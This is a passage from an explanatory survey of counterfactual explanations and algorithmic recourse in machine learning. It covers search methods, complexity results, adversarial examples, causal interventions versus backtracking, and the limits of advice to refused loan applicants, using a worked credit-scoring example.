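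Varied answers may not be sensible. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, DiCE gave four ways to reach a predicted income above $50,000, and one was to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Users can prevent this by marking features as fixed or setting limits on them. Mothilal and colleagues also suggested filtering out answers that break known causal relations, such as a higher degree at a lower age.

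The closest counterfactual may be implausible, lying in a region where the model had little training data. Even if it is realistic, there may be no realistic way to reach it. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) addressed both problems by letting the search move only between real records.

FACE treats each past case as a point and links pairs that are close together. Each link has a weight, which is its length multiplied by a factor that grows where data are sparse. The experiments used the negative logarithm of the density as this factor, so a link where the density is 0.01 has more than six times the weight of an equally long link where it is 0.5. Users can delete links they consider impossible, such as those between people of different sexes, or unacceptable, such as those that involve a divorce. A standard route-finding algorithm then looks for the path with the lowest total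 weight to a record that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region. On images of handwritten digits, the path from a 0 to an 8 ran through zeros that looked increasingly like an 8.

However, the links join different people, so a chain of applicants with slightly higher savings shows that such applicants exist, but not that any of them moved from one point to the next. FACE also can't offer a combination of values that isn't already in the data, and under strict settings it may find no path. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the approach with a statistical model of the data and penalizes each small segment of a path according to how improbable its values are.

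**Images and text.** Unlike an entry on a loan form, a single pixel means nothing by itself, and changing pixels independently tends to produce noise. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that use an image generator to make the changes. One kind of generator, the variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds an image from them. The search alters those numbers instead of the pixels, which tends to keep the result looking like a real image. Diffusion models add noise to the image and then remove it step by step, while the classifier under study steers the result towards the other decision. Medical researchers have used diffusion models to turn a scan showing disease into a healthy version of the same scan, so that the difference between the two marks the affected region. For text,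 a language model can make the changes.

A generator's changes reflect what was typical in its training data. If most healthy scans in that data came from young patients, the generator might make the patient look younger as well as healthier, even if the classifier ignores age.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a model, such as a photograph with imperceptible changes that make a classifier misidentify the object in it. The usual way to find one is to search for the smallest change that alters the output, which is also how Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual. They called one such attack method "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues identified conditions under which popular methods from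 the two fields are equivalent, and proved limits on how much their solutions can otherwise differ.

Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Adversarial examples use different distance measures, which tend to produce tiny changes to many inputs, and the results often aren't realistic images. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), replied that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the inputs mean anything to people. A person can understand "savings of 10" but not a list of 400 altered pixels.

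Freiesleben disagrees and imagines a classifier that is always right. A search could still turn a picture of a 3 into a similar picture of a 9, which the classifier would correctly call a 9. The new picture is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. An adversarial example also needs only to be close to the original, not the closest possible. In his loan example, an applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has, without changing anything but the form.

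His argument shows that the two concepts differ, but it doesn't provide a way to distinguish them during the search. The search minimises a sum that contains the model's output but not the correct answer, so it can't rule out misclassified inputs. The risk is greatest with images, because real photographs make up a minute share of all possible pixel patterns. The nearest input with another label therefore probably lies where the model has learned little and is often wrong.

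### Which models make the search hard?

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, including Barceló and colleagues' 2020 results on linear formulas, decision trees and neural networks. Most of the collected results concern yes/no inputs.

| Model | Finding the smallest change |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with a threshold | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | NP-complete |
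| Several linear formulas voting together | NP-complete |
| Sum of many decision trees | NP-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete) |
| Linear formula, with a neural network judging plausibility | NP-complete |

A single decision tree is easy to search because each end point corresponds to a short list of conditions. An algorithm can go through the end points that give the wanted decision and count how many inputs would have to change to reach each one. With 100 trees of ten end points each, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider. The last row matters for the methods above because a plausibility requirement can make the search hard even for a model as simple as the lender's.

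How hard a counterfactual is to compute can depend as much on the distance measure as on the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the majority label among the *k* most similar cases on file. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that, for numerical inputs and a fixed *k*, an algorithm can quickly check whether a counterfactual exists within a given straight-line distance. The same problem is NP-complete when distance is measured as the total change across features, which tends to give counterfactuals that alter fewer features.

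Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' sum. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no inputs. The proofs build a logic puzzle into the model so that an input reaches the target output only if it solves the puzzle. If missing the target is weighted heavily enough relative to distance, a solution scores far better than any failure, so even a crude approximation would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

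Most lenders have approved applications on file, and each of these is already a valid counterfactual for a refused applicant, though perhaps a distant one. But lenders can't count on finding a change close to the smallest one that would get the applicant approved. Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of roughly ln *n* of the smallest for a neural network with *n* neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

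These are worst-case results, and little is known about numerical inputs such as income, or about methods that use causal models. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers stop insisting on the best counterfactual and look for one with reasonable properties. They add that some kinds of model may be unsuitable for applications that need the exact minimum.

It is also hard to check that a counterfactual is the closest one. Amgoud and Cooper show that this check is co-NP-complete for models written as logical formulas with yes/no inputs. This means that anyone shown a closer counterfactual can quickly refute the claim, but there is no known quick way to confirm it. An applicant with access to the model could easily confirm that savings of 10 would bring approval, but if the model is complex, she might have to trust that no smaller change would.

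### Nine requirements and five types of explanation

Some desirable properties of explanations conflict, so no amount of computing power would produce an explanation with all of them. Amgoud and Cooper state nine requirements and identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy. One combines strong validity with always offering entirely new values. Another requires an explanation to contain only values the person already has, and also requires that putting those values into her application change the decision. This is impossible because putting in values she already has leaves the application unchanged.

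All seven combinations include the requirement that every question gets an answer. A method can therefore avoid the conflicts by sometimes returning no answer, or it can always answer and give up some other requirement.

Amgoud and Cooper show that the requirements lead to five types of explanation. They use a small model that picks an outing for a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

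| Type | What it says | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Without these values, no case gets this decision | "Hot", for the beach |
| Local necessary reason | Replacing these values with any others would change the decision in this case | "Mild", for a climber sent to the mountain |
| Global sufficient reason | Every case with these values gets another decision | "Freezing and skiing", against the cinema |
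| Sceptical sufficient reason | As above, and all the values are new to this case | "Hot", for a reader sent to the cinema on a freezing day |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into this case changes its decision | "Skiing", for the same reader |

"Skiing" is only a credulous reason because a skier on a mild day still goes to the cinema. In the lender example, savings of 10, which are only weakly valid, are also only a credulous reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that picks the closest valid change gives explanations of this type, whatever distance it uses. Choosing another distance can change the explanation from savings to income, but it still won't be a rule that holds for other applicants.

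They think necessary reasons may suit people better because they are shorter. "Because it was hot" covers every other temperature, whereas sufficient reasons have to list the alternatives. But their view rests on general findings that people like concise explanations, and necessary reasons often don't exist. The reader sent to the cinema has no necessary reason, because for each set of her values some replacement still leads to the cinema.

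A credulous reason always exists if the model gives more than one decision. It may not exist if the explanation is limited to changes the person can make, and it doesn't for the applicant who can raise neither her income nor her savings.

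## When one variable is changed, what happens to the others?

When the refused applicant asks what income would have brought approval, she doesn't specify what happens to her savings and debt. They could stay at their actual values, or change as a higher income would have changed them. We could also ask how she would have come to earn more, and work out her savings and debt from that history. People use the same words for all three questions, but the answers differ for this applicant.

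### A causal model of one applicant

A structural causal model can separate the three questions. It is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes and on background conditions, which are inputs that the model does not itself explain. Suppose the following equations describe the lender's applicants, with money in thousands of dollars:

income = 20 + 4 × years of experience + income term

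savings = 0.2 × income − 4 + savings term

debt = 2 × years of experience + debt term

Each of the three "terms" covers everything about a person that the rest of its equation leaves out, such as a well-paying employer, an inheritance or a student loan. Together with experience, they are the background conditions. The applicant has 5 years of experience and all her terms are 0, so her income is 20 + 20 = 40, her savings are 8 − 4 = 4 and her debt is 10.

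Each equation runs only from cause to effect. A windfall in someone's savings account doesn't raise her salary, even though algebra lets us rearrange the second equation to put income on the left.

### Three answers to one question

With savings fixed at 4 and debt at 10, approval requires income + 8 − 10 = 50, so income must be 52.

**An intervention on income.** An intervention sets a variable from outside, leaving its causes alone and letting its effects follow. Experience remains 5, so debt remains 10, but savings become 0.2 × income − 4. The score is then

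income + 2 × (0.2 × income − 4) − 10 = 1.4 × income − 18.

This reaches 50 when income is 68 ÷ 1.4, or about 48.57. Her savings would have been 5.71.

**Backtracking to more experience.** Backtracking means supposing that earlier conditions had differed, with the causal equations unchanged. With *e* years of experience, income is 20 + 4*e*, savings are 0.2 × (20 + 4*e*) − 4 = 0.8*e*, and debt is 2*e*. The score is

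20 + 4*e* + 1.6*e* − 2*e* = 20 + 3.6*e*,

which reaches 50 at 8.33 years. Her income would have been 53.33.

| | Experience | Income | Savings | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 5 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 38 |
| Savings and debt held fixed | not used | 52 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| Intervention on income | 5 | 48.57 | 5.71 | 10 | 50 |
| Backtracking to experience | 8.33 | 53.33 | 6.67 | 16.67 | 50 |

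The intervention gives the lowest figure because part of the extra income ends up as savings. Backtracking gives the highest because in this model more years of work also bring more debt. Answers to the forward form of the query differ in the same way. If her income had been 50, her score would have been 48 with the other inputs fixed, 52 after an intervention and 47 with backtracking, and only the intervention would have led to approval.

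Let *f* be the lender's formula, *u* the applicant's actual background conditions and *i* the supposed income. Holding the rest fixed means computing *f*(*i*, 4, 10). Intervening means computing *f*(*i*, savings*ᵢ*(*u*), debt*ᵢ*(*u*)), where the subscript means that *i* replaces the equation for income. Backtracking means keeping every equation, replacing *u* with different background conditions *u*\*, and computing *f*(income(*u*\*), savings(*u*\*), debt(*u*\*)).

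Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) point out in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* that the method Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 doesn't trace a change forward to its effects or back to its causes. Its answer still corresponds to a possible applicant. At an income of 52, the savings equation predicts savings of 6.4, so someone with savings of 4 has a savings term of −2.4. As a claim about the world, "income of 52, all else equal" describes a woman who earns 12,000 more but whose saving habits are worse by exactly enough to keep her savings unchanged.

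### Infer, intervene, predict

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave interventions their standard mathematical form. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) defines what *Y* would have been, had *X* been *x*, in a case with background *u*:

*Yₓ*(*u*) = *Y* computed at *u* in the model *Mₓ*,

where *Mₓ* is the original model with the equation for *X* deleted and the constant *x* in its place. To apply this to a real case, one first has to find out what *u* was, so the calculation has three steps.

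1. Infer the background conditions from the known facts (Pearl's word is "abduction").
2. Intervene by replacing the equation for the changed variable.
3. Predict the outcome by solving the modified equations with the inferred background.

The first step makes the answer specific to a person. If the applicant had savings of 7 instead of 4, we would infer a savings term of 3 and carry it into the third step. Her score would be 1.4 × income − 12, and an income of 44.29 would have been enough.

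Often the facts fit more than one background. For example, if the lender didn't record experience, an income of 40 could belong to someone with 5 years of experience and an average employer, or someone with 3 years and a generous one. The first step then assigns each background a probability, and the answer is the total probability of the backgrounds under which the outcome occurs.

This procedure differs from looking up people who actually earn more. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show the gap with a small model:

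*X* = *U_X*, *Y* = *X* + *U_Y*, *Z* = *X* + *Y* + *U_Z*

The three background terms are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In this case, *X* is 1, *Y* is 2 and *Z* is 2, so the terms must be 1, 1 and −1. Among all cases where *Y* happens to be 3, *X* averages 1.5 and *Z* averages 4.5. If someone set *Y* to 3 in cases chosen at random, *X* would average 0 and *Z* would average 3. In the original case, setting *Y* to 3 leaves *X* at 1 and makes *Z* 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. A lender who compares the applicant with people who happen to earn 52 is making the first kind of comparison, and those people will tend to have more experience and more debt than she does.

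An intervention also needs a definite value. Neither "had you earned more" nor "had you earned 49 or 52" specifies one. Pearl (2017) shows why this matters in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* with travellers who regret not asking their taxi driver for either of the town's other two restaurants. Drivers take 80% of passengers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others, which suggests even odds between the remaining two. But suppose a tenth of the drivers always go to the third restaurant, and the rest choose only between the first and the second. With the first ruled out, nine drivers in ten would go to the second. The original percentages are the same either way, so the answer depends on how individual drivers choose, which those percentages don't show.

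### Closest worlds and small miracles

Lewis's closest possible worlds are a counterpart to Pearl's deleted equation. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. In Lewis's 1973 theory, "If A had been the case, C would have been" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. The definition doesn't specify which similarities count.

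Kit Fine objected that it gives the wrong result for "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." A world where he presses it and a fault stops the signal looks far more like ours than a world in ruins, so the holocaust should not follow. Lewis (1979) answered in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* by ranking the similarities that matter:

1. avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature;
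2. make the stretch of history that matches ours perfectly as large as possible;
3. avoid even small, local violations;
4. give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

On this ranking, the closest world in which Nixon presses the button is exactly like ours until shortly before he acts. Then a "small miracle" occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain, and afterwards events follow the laws again. Stopping the signal would require a second miracle, and the resulting world would still resemble ours only approximately, because Nixon's fingerprint on the button and his memory of pressing it would remain, and erasing every trace would require a huge miracle.

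The ranking also explains why Lewis rejected backtracking as the ordinary way to understand a what-if. He assumed deterministic laws, so two worlds that obey them are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. A world where Nixon presses the button without any miracle must therefore differ from ours throughout its past. Lewis credits Jonathan Bennett with the point that we know far too little about such worlds to tell which what-ifs would be true. A structural causal model avoids this difficulty because it is small, so backtracking from the applicant's income stops at her experience and her income term.

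Lewis accepted that people sometimes backtrack. In an example he took from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thought both arguments were acceptable in the right conversation. He treated the first as the standard reading, which people soon return to, and noticed that people naturally use the phrase "would have to have been" for the second.

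For the applicant, Lewis's standard reading resembles the intervention in that her work history stays the same and a small miracle raises her pay. They differ because the second priority favours a late miracle. If the extra pay had arrived only last month, she would have had no time to save from it and would have needed an income of about 52. The causal equations give 48.57 because they leave out time and assume that savings have already adjusted to income.

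Other philosophers have attacked the ranking itself. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that in many ordinary cases the ranking fails to make the past independent of the present, because of how irreversible physical processes behave. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, wanted a theory that would accept backward what-ifs as well as forward ones. His example, which sounds ordinary, is that if Stevenson had been president in 1953, he would have won the 1952 election.

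The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further problem for Lewis's ranking. Someone declines to bet on a coin, which then lands heads, and a friend says, "if you had bet heads you would have won". The remark seems true only if the coin still lands heads in the imagined world, but Lewis's ranking gives little or no weight to that kind of later match with the actual world. A causal model holds the coin's result fixed because the toss doesn't depend on the bet. For the same reason, the applicant's debt stays at 10 when we intervene on her income.

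Pearl concluded that a theory of what-ifs should start from the mechanisms and treat similarity as secondary. He also proved that his interventions are a special case of Lewis's approach to the probability of what-ifs, which moves the probability of each world that the supposition rules out to the closest worlds where the supposition is true. The result holds if worlds that share a past count as equally similar, and if equally similar worlds receive probability in proportion to what they already had.

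Reasoning from the closest possible worlds can also produce backtracking. According to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), backtracking arises when the closest state may differ from the actual one in its background conditions, but not when it must share them. The disagreement is therefore more about what must stay the same than about whether to look for the closest alternative.

### Changing the background and keeping the laws

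Von Kügelgen and colleagues present the choice between interventions and backtracking as a dilemma. In a deterministic model, the equations and the background conditions together determine everything that happens. For something to have been different, either an equation must have failed (intervention) or the background conditions must have differed (backtracking).

A firing squad example shows the difference between interventional and backtracking counterfactuals. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. The two approaches disagree about what would have happened if A had not shot. Under an intervention, A's rifle jams or A disobeys, but B still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Under backtracking, both riflemen always obey, so A could only have held fire because no order came. B would then not have shot either, and the prisoner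 would be alive.

Backtracking usually allows several histories. In the small model with *X*, *Y* and *Z*, supposing that *Y* had been 3 requires *U_X* and *U_Y* to add up to 3. Raising only *U_Y* gives *X* = 1 and *Z* = 3, the same result as the intervention. Raising only *U_X* gives *X* = 2 and *Z* = 4. Splitting the increase equally between them gives *X* = 1.5 and *Z* = 3.5, and infinitely many other splits are possible.

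Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore add a "backtracking conditional", *P_B*(*u*\* | *u*), to weigh the alternatives. It gives the probability of each alternative background *u*\* given the actual background *u*, before anyone considers the facts or the supposition. The calculation again takes three steps.

1. Give each pair of an actual and an alternative background the weight *P*(*u*) × *P_B*(*u*\* | *u*). Discard pairs in which *u* conflicts with the known facts or *u*\* with the supposition, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
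2. For each *u*\*, add up the weights of the remaining pairs that contain it.
3. Solve the original equations for each *u*\* to get the probabilities of the outcomes.

In their example, the rule is a normal distribution centred on the actual background. Let *r* be the variance it allows *U_X* divided by the variance it allows *U_Y*. When *Y* is 3, the expected value of *X* is 1 + *r*/(1 + *r*), which is 1.5 if the variances are equal. The expected value approaches 1 if *U_X* is much less likely to change than *U_Y*, and 2 if *U_Y* is much less likely to change than *U_X*.

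The same choice matters for the applicant when both her experience and her income term can vary. Each extra year of experience adds 3.6 points to her score, and each extra $1,000 in the income term adds 1.4. If the rule uses normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 year and $4,000, the most probable way to reach a score of 50 is about one more year and $6,000 more in the income term, which gives an income of $49,960. With standard deviations of 2 years and $2,000, it is nearly three more years and about $1,100 more in the income term, which gives an income of $52,710. Both answers backtrack using the same equations for the same applicant, and they differ only because the standard deviations do.

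Von Kügelgen and colleagues list some properties that seem reasonable for such a rule. The most probable alternative should be the actual background itself, the rule should give the same value in both directions, and separate conditions should vary separately. They don't insist on closeness, though. One family of rules makes *P_B*(*u*\* | *u*) proportional to

*P*(*u*\*)^α × exp(−β × *d*(*u*\*, *u*)),

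where *d* is a distance between backgrounds. A large β favours backgrounds like the applicant's own, while a large α favours common ones. With β at 0 and α at 1, her actual history drops out of the rule entirely, and the calculation describes a typical approved applicant.

A backtracking query sometimes has no answer. If everyone's savings were exactly 0.2 × income − 4, an income of 52 would always come with savings of 6.4, so no background conditions could produce that income with savings of 4. An intervention could still set both values.

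Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention, because it depends only on which background leads to which values. Suppose no applicant had an income term, and compare two theories of debt. In the first, debt is 2 × experience. In the second, people borrow according to what they earn, and debt is 0.5 × income − 10. Since income is always 20 + 4 × experience, both theories predict the same debt for every applicant, and backtracking to experience gives 53.33 under both. An intervention on income gives 48.57 under the first theory but 53.33 under the second, where a raise also leads to more borrowing. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that one can't tell from backtracking answers which variable causes which.

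### Naming what may vary

Full backtracking lets every background condition differ, including ones irrelevant to the question. De Aguas and Jullum (2026) address this in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* by having the modeller choose a "scope", the set of background conditions that may vary. All other conditions keep their actual values. If *e* stands for the conditions in the scope and *ē* for the rest, the actual background is (*e*, *ē*) and every alternative has the form (*e*\*, *ē*). A separate rule, the "kernel" *K*(*e*\* | *e*, *ē*), gives the probability of each new value of *e*. An empty scope leaves the case unchanged, and a scope containing every background condition gives full backtracking.

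For the applicant, naming the scope settles most of the earlier ambiguity.

| What may vary | What approval requires | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Income term only | an income term of 8.57 | 48.57 |
| Experience only | 8.33 years | 53.33 |
| Savings term only | a savings term of 6 | 40 |

If only the income term can vary, the result is exactly the same as the intervention. Income rises by 8.57 for reasons unrelated to experience, savings change accordingly, and debt stays the same. If only the savings term can vary, her income cannot change, because everything that determines it is fixed. The question "What if she had earned 45?" then has no answer, though she could still have been approved with savings of 10 and her actual income.

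De Aguas and Jullum call a supposition feasible if the chosen scope and kernel can produce it. A feasible supposition remains feasible when the scope is widened, provided the wider kernel still allows the newly freed conditions to stay as they were.

They apply the method to the same equations for *X*, *Y* and *Z*, again supposing that *Y* had been 3.

| What may vary | Result |
|---|---|
| *U_Y* | *X* = 1, *Z* = 3, as with an intervention |
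| *U_X* | *X* = 2, *Z* = 4 |
| *U_X* and *U_Y* | a range of values for *X* and *Z*, with *U_Z* pinned |
| *U_Z* | no answer, since *Y* stays at 2 |
| everything | the same averages as for *U_X* and *U_Y*, with more spread in *Z* |

When every variance in the kernel is set to 1, *X* averages 1.5 and *Z* averages 3.5 in both the third and last rows. But the variance of *Z* is 0.5 in the third row and 1.5 in the last. The difference comes entirely from *U_Z*, which doesn't affect *Y* and didn't need to change.

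De Aguas and Jullum also tried the method on UCI Adult, a standard dataset of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They took a causal graph from earlier research, fitted its equations to 31,655 records and trained a classifier on education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation. The classifier was right for 79% of the people in a separate test set. They then generated 1,000 alternative backgrounds for each of 200 people predicted to have a low income. A similarity setting ranged from 0, where the freed conditions are drawn afresh, to 1, where they don't change.

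The table gives the average share of alternatives in which the prediction became favourable.

| What may vary | Similarity 0 | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education's background term | 7.6% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Background terms of all four inputs | 8.2% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Everything, including age, sex and native country | 8.9% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

Pinning a variable's background term doesn't guarantee that the variable will keep its actual value. With only education's term free and similarity at 0, education was higher in 99.6% of successful alternatives, averaged over people. But weekly hours were also higher in 76.6% and occupation was different in 63.3%, although the background terms of both were pinned, because more education had changed them through the equations.

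With similarity set high, at 0.9, and only education's term free to vary, the search found a successful alternative for 42.5% of the 200 people, compared with 80.5% when everything could vary. Explanations computed at that setting therefore describe only some of the people who received the unfavourable prediction.

De Aguas and Jullum also asked how much of an explanation can be recovered without the kernel. Among people with an unfavourable prediction who would have had a favourable one, they estimated how often the alternative included at least a bachelor's degree, separately for men and women. They then kept only three overall shares: unfavourable predictions in reality, favourable ones in the alternatives, and favourable ones with a degree. In 16 of 18 combinations of scope, similarity and sex, these were compatible with any answer from 0 to 100%. Adding the share of people who moved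 from unfavourable to favourable narrowed the typical range to about 12 percentage points. Researchers can't calculate that share from ordinary data, because each person appears only once, with her actual history.

Some of these explanations can be restated as changes to visible features, provided that the change affects the outcome only through those features and the value chosen does not carry hidden information about how the person would respond to it. The applicant's case illustrates the first condition. Changing her experience to 8.33 years gives a score of 50. Setting only her income to the resulting 53.33 would give 56.67, because experience also affects debt, which would stay at 10. Setting both income and debt to their resulting values reproduces the score of 50.

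The method makes assumptions visible but can't confirm them. De Aguas and Jullum state that observational data don't determine the kernel, and they recommend reporting results for a range of settings. Their causal graph for the census data is a benchmark taken from other work, and they draw no conclusions from it about what determines income.

### Which reading suits which purpose?

Someone auditing the lender's formula should hold the other inputs fixed. An extra thousand of income then adds 1 point, which is the weight the formula gives to income. After an intervention on income, it adds 1.4 points, because the extra income also raises savings, which adds 0.4. With backtracking to experience, each extra thousand comes with a gain of only 0.9 points. An auditor who reported 1.4 as the weight of income would misstate the formula, even with a perfect causal model. Holding inputs fixed also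 needs no causal model, so the auditor and the lender can agree on the answer without agreeing on how people come to save or borrow.

An applicant planning what to do needs an explanation based on interventions, because a raise will affect her savings whether or not the explanation accounts for it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues otherwise argue for backtracking, but they accept that interventions are needed for algorithmic recourse (advice on actions that could lead to a better decision). The causal equations are again hard to establish.

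The answer also depends on which variable her action would change. If a different employer would pay her more for the same experience, she needs an income of 48.57. If she can earn more only by working for longer, the intervention is on experience, and she needs 8.33 years of experience and an income of 53.33. Backtracking gives the same answer here because nothing else in the model causes experience, so supposing that it had been different is equivalent to setting it to a different value.

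Backtracking suits questions about how a decision came about. A loan officer might ask what in an applicant's history would have to have been different for her to be creditworthy, and "her income would have jumped for no reason" is a poor answer. For such questions, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose explaining a refusal by the input values that would most probably have accompanied an approval, given the applicant's actual case. Because the causal equations still hold, these values stay close to combinations found in real data. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose the rule for weighing the alternatives.

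Psychological evidence suggests that people switch between readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Tobias Gerstenberg and co-authors in which participants backtracked more often when asked about the causes of a supposed event, while most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects.

Questions about sex or race are harder to classify. "She would have been hired had she not been a woman" doesn't correspond to any action an employer or applicant could take. Pearl gives the sentence a definite meaning, without anyone having to carry out the change, by writing a fictitious equation for gender and then deleting it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether such attributes are causes at all, and they suggest backtracking as a direction for future work on fairness. A restricted form of backtracking could let the background condition for sex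 vary and hold all the others fixed. The applicant's education and occupation would still change wherever the equations make them depend on sex, so comparing a man and a woman with the same qualifications would require holding those variables fixed as well.

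## What goes wrong when the variables held fixed are unstated or inconsistent?

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that an income of 52 would have been enough, without adding that this assumes savings of 4 and a debt of 10. She takes it as advice, works for three more years and reaches 52. By the causal equations, her savings have risen to 0.2 × 52 − 4 = 6.4 and her debt to 2 × 8 = 16. Her score is 52 + 12.8 − 16 = 48.8, and the lender refuses her again. The lender's statement was true of its formula, but it failed as advice because the extra years that raised her income also added 6 to her debt.

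If a new employer had raised her pay to 52 straight away, her savings would have risen too and her debt would have stayed at 10. She would have scored 54.8, nearly 5 points more than she needed. A pay target of 52 is therefore too low if she works for longer and too high if she changes jobs.

Leaving the other variables unstated can also change which option looks best. Suppose the applicant finds it 1.8 times as hard to add $1,000 to savings as to income.

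| Option | Change needed | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| More savings | 6 | 10.8 |
| More income, with savings held at 4 | 12 | 12 |
| More income, with savings following | 8.57 | 8.57 |

Saving more is easier than earning more if savings are held fixed when income changes, but earning more is easier if savings rise with income. If they do rise, an adviser who works out each option with the other inputs fixed would recommend the harder option.

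Mixing the two rules also misleads people. A second lender might use the same formula but count the savings that come with a raise. It would tell her she needs an income of 48.57, while the first says 52. She would reasonably conclude that the second lender is less strict, although the two would make the same decision about every application.

### When a counterfactual works as advice

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proved that making the changes in an ordinary counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only if the changed variables don't affect the model's other inputs. In the applicant's case, savings and debt meet this condition, but income doesn't, because it affects savings. She could match the counterfactual in which her income is 52 only if she saved none of the raise.

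The effects of a change can also work against the person. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, in standardised units. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If her spending stayed the same, another 0.5 of income would be enough. If she spends half of anything extra she earns, she needs another 1, and if she spends 80% of it, 2.5. If she spends all of it, no raise will get her the loan.

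Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore search for the intervention that takes the least effort, instead of the closest input that would change the decision, and use causal equations to calculate its effects. They proved that this intervention never takes more effort than acting on an ordinary counterfactual that works, provided that action is also permitted, because the search picks the easiest permitted action that works.

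A test on German credit records compared ordinary counterfactual advice with causal advice, using four variables: sex, age, amount borrowed and repayment period. One model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The ordinary counterfactual changed only his age, to 38, which meant waiting six years. The causal method's advice was to apply a year later for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the measure of effort used in the test, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

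These figures count only what a person changes deliberately, so they leave out the shorter repayment period. The researchers estimated the causal equations by linear regression on the same kind of records and didn't follow any real borrowers. Whether the advice with the lower figure would have worked depends on whether those equations are right.

### "Fixed" can mean two things

Many search programs let users mark some features as fixed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera point out that this fails to distinguish variables a person can't change directly from variables that can't change at all. Nobody can directly set their own credit score, but it may rise when their salary or savings do. If the applicant can't choose to save more, a program might list her savings as fixed and then recommend an income of 52, although 48.57 would be enough because her savings would rise with her income.

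Advice to change two variables at once is similarly ambiguous. Suppose the lender suggests "5,000 more income and 3,000 more savings." If this means total savings of 7, her score is 45 + 14 − 10 = 49, a refusal. If it means 3,000 on top of whatever she saves from her higher income, her savings are 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 and her score is 51, an approval. In the first case, the new value replaces the causal equation for savings. In the second, it adds to what the equation produces. Sometimes only one of these is possible. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera note that an insulin injection adds to what a patient's body produces and can't switch off the body's own regulation.

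A single action can also change several inputs together. Counterfactual explanations assume that a recommended change in a feature corresponds clearly to something a person can do, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). Finding a better-paid job raises an applicant's income, but it also resets her length of employment, which many lenders consider. Wachter and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2017 and suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career. This makes the counterfactual more realistic but requires knowing how the two are related.

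### When nobody knows the causal equations

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera accept that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that this is a problem for anyone who recommends actions. Someone who holds the other inputs fixed is also making a causal assumption, namely that the inputs don't affect one another or that a person can keep them constant without effort.

The reply is right about advice, but the lender could instead describe only its formula and state which variables that description holds fixed. Advice from a guessed causal model is also not necessarily better than advice that ignores causes.

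More data can't fully remove the difficulty. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, whatever data are available, no one can in general guarantee that advice will work without knowing the true equations, unless the changed variables have no effects on other inputs. This is because two sets of equations can give the same predictions for every group but different predictions for an individual.

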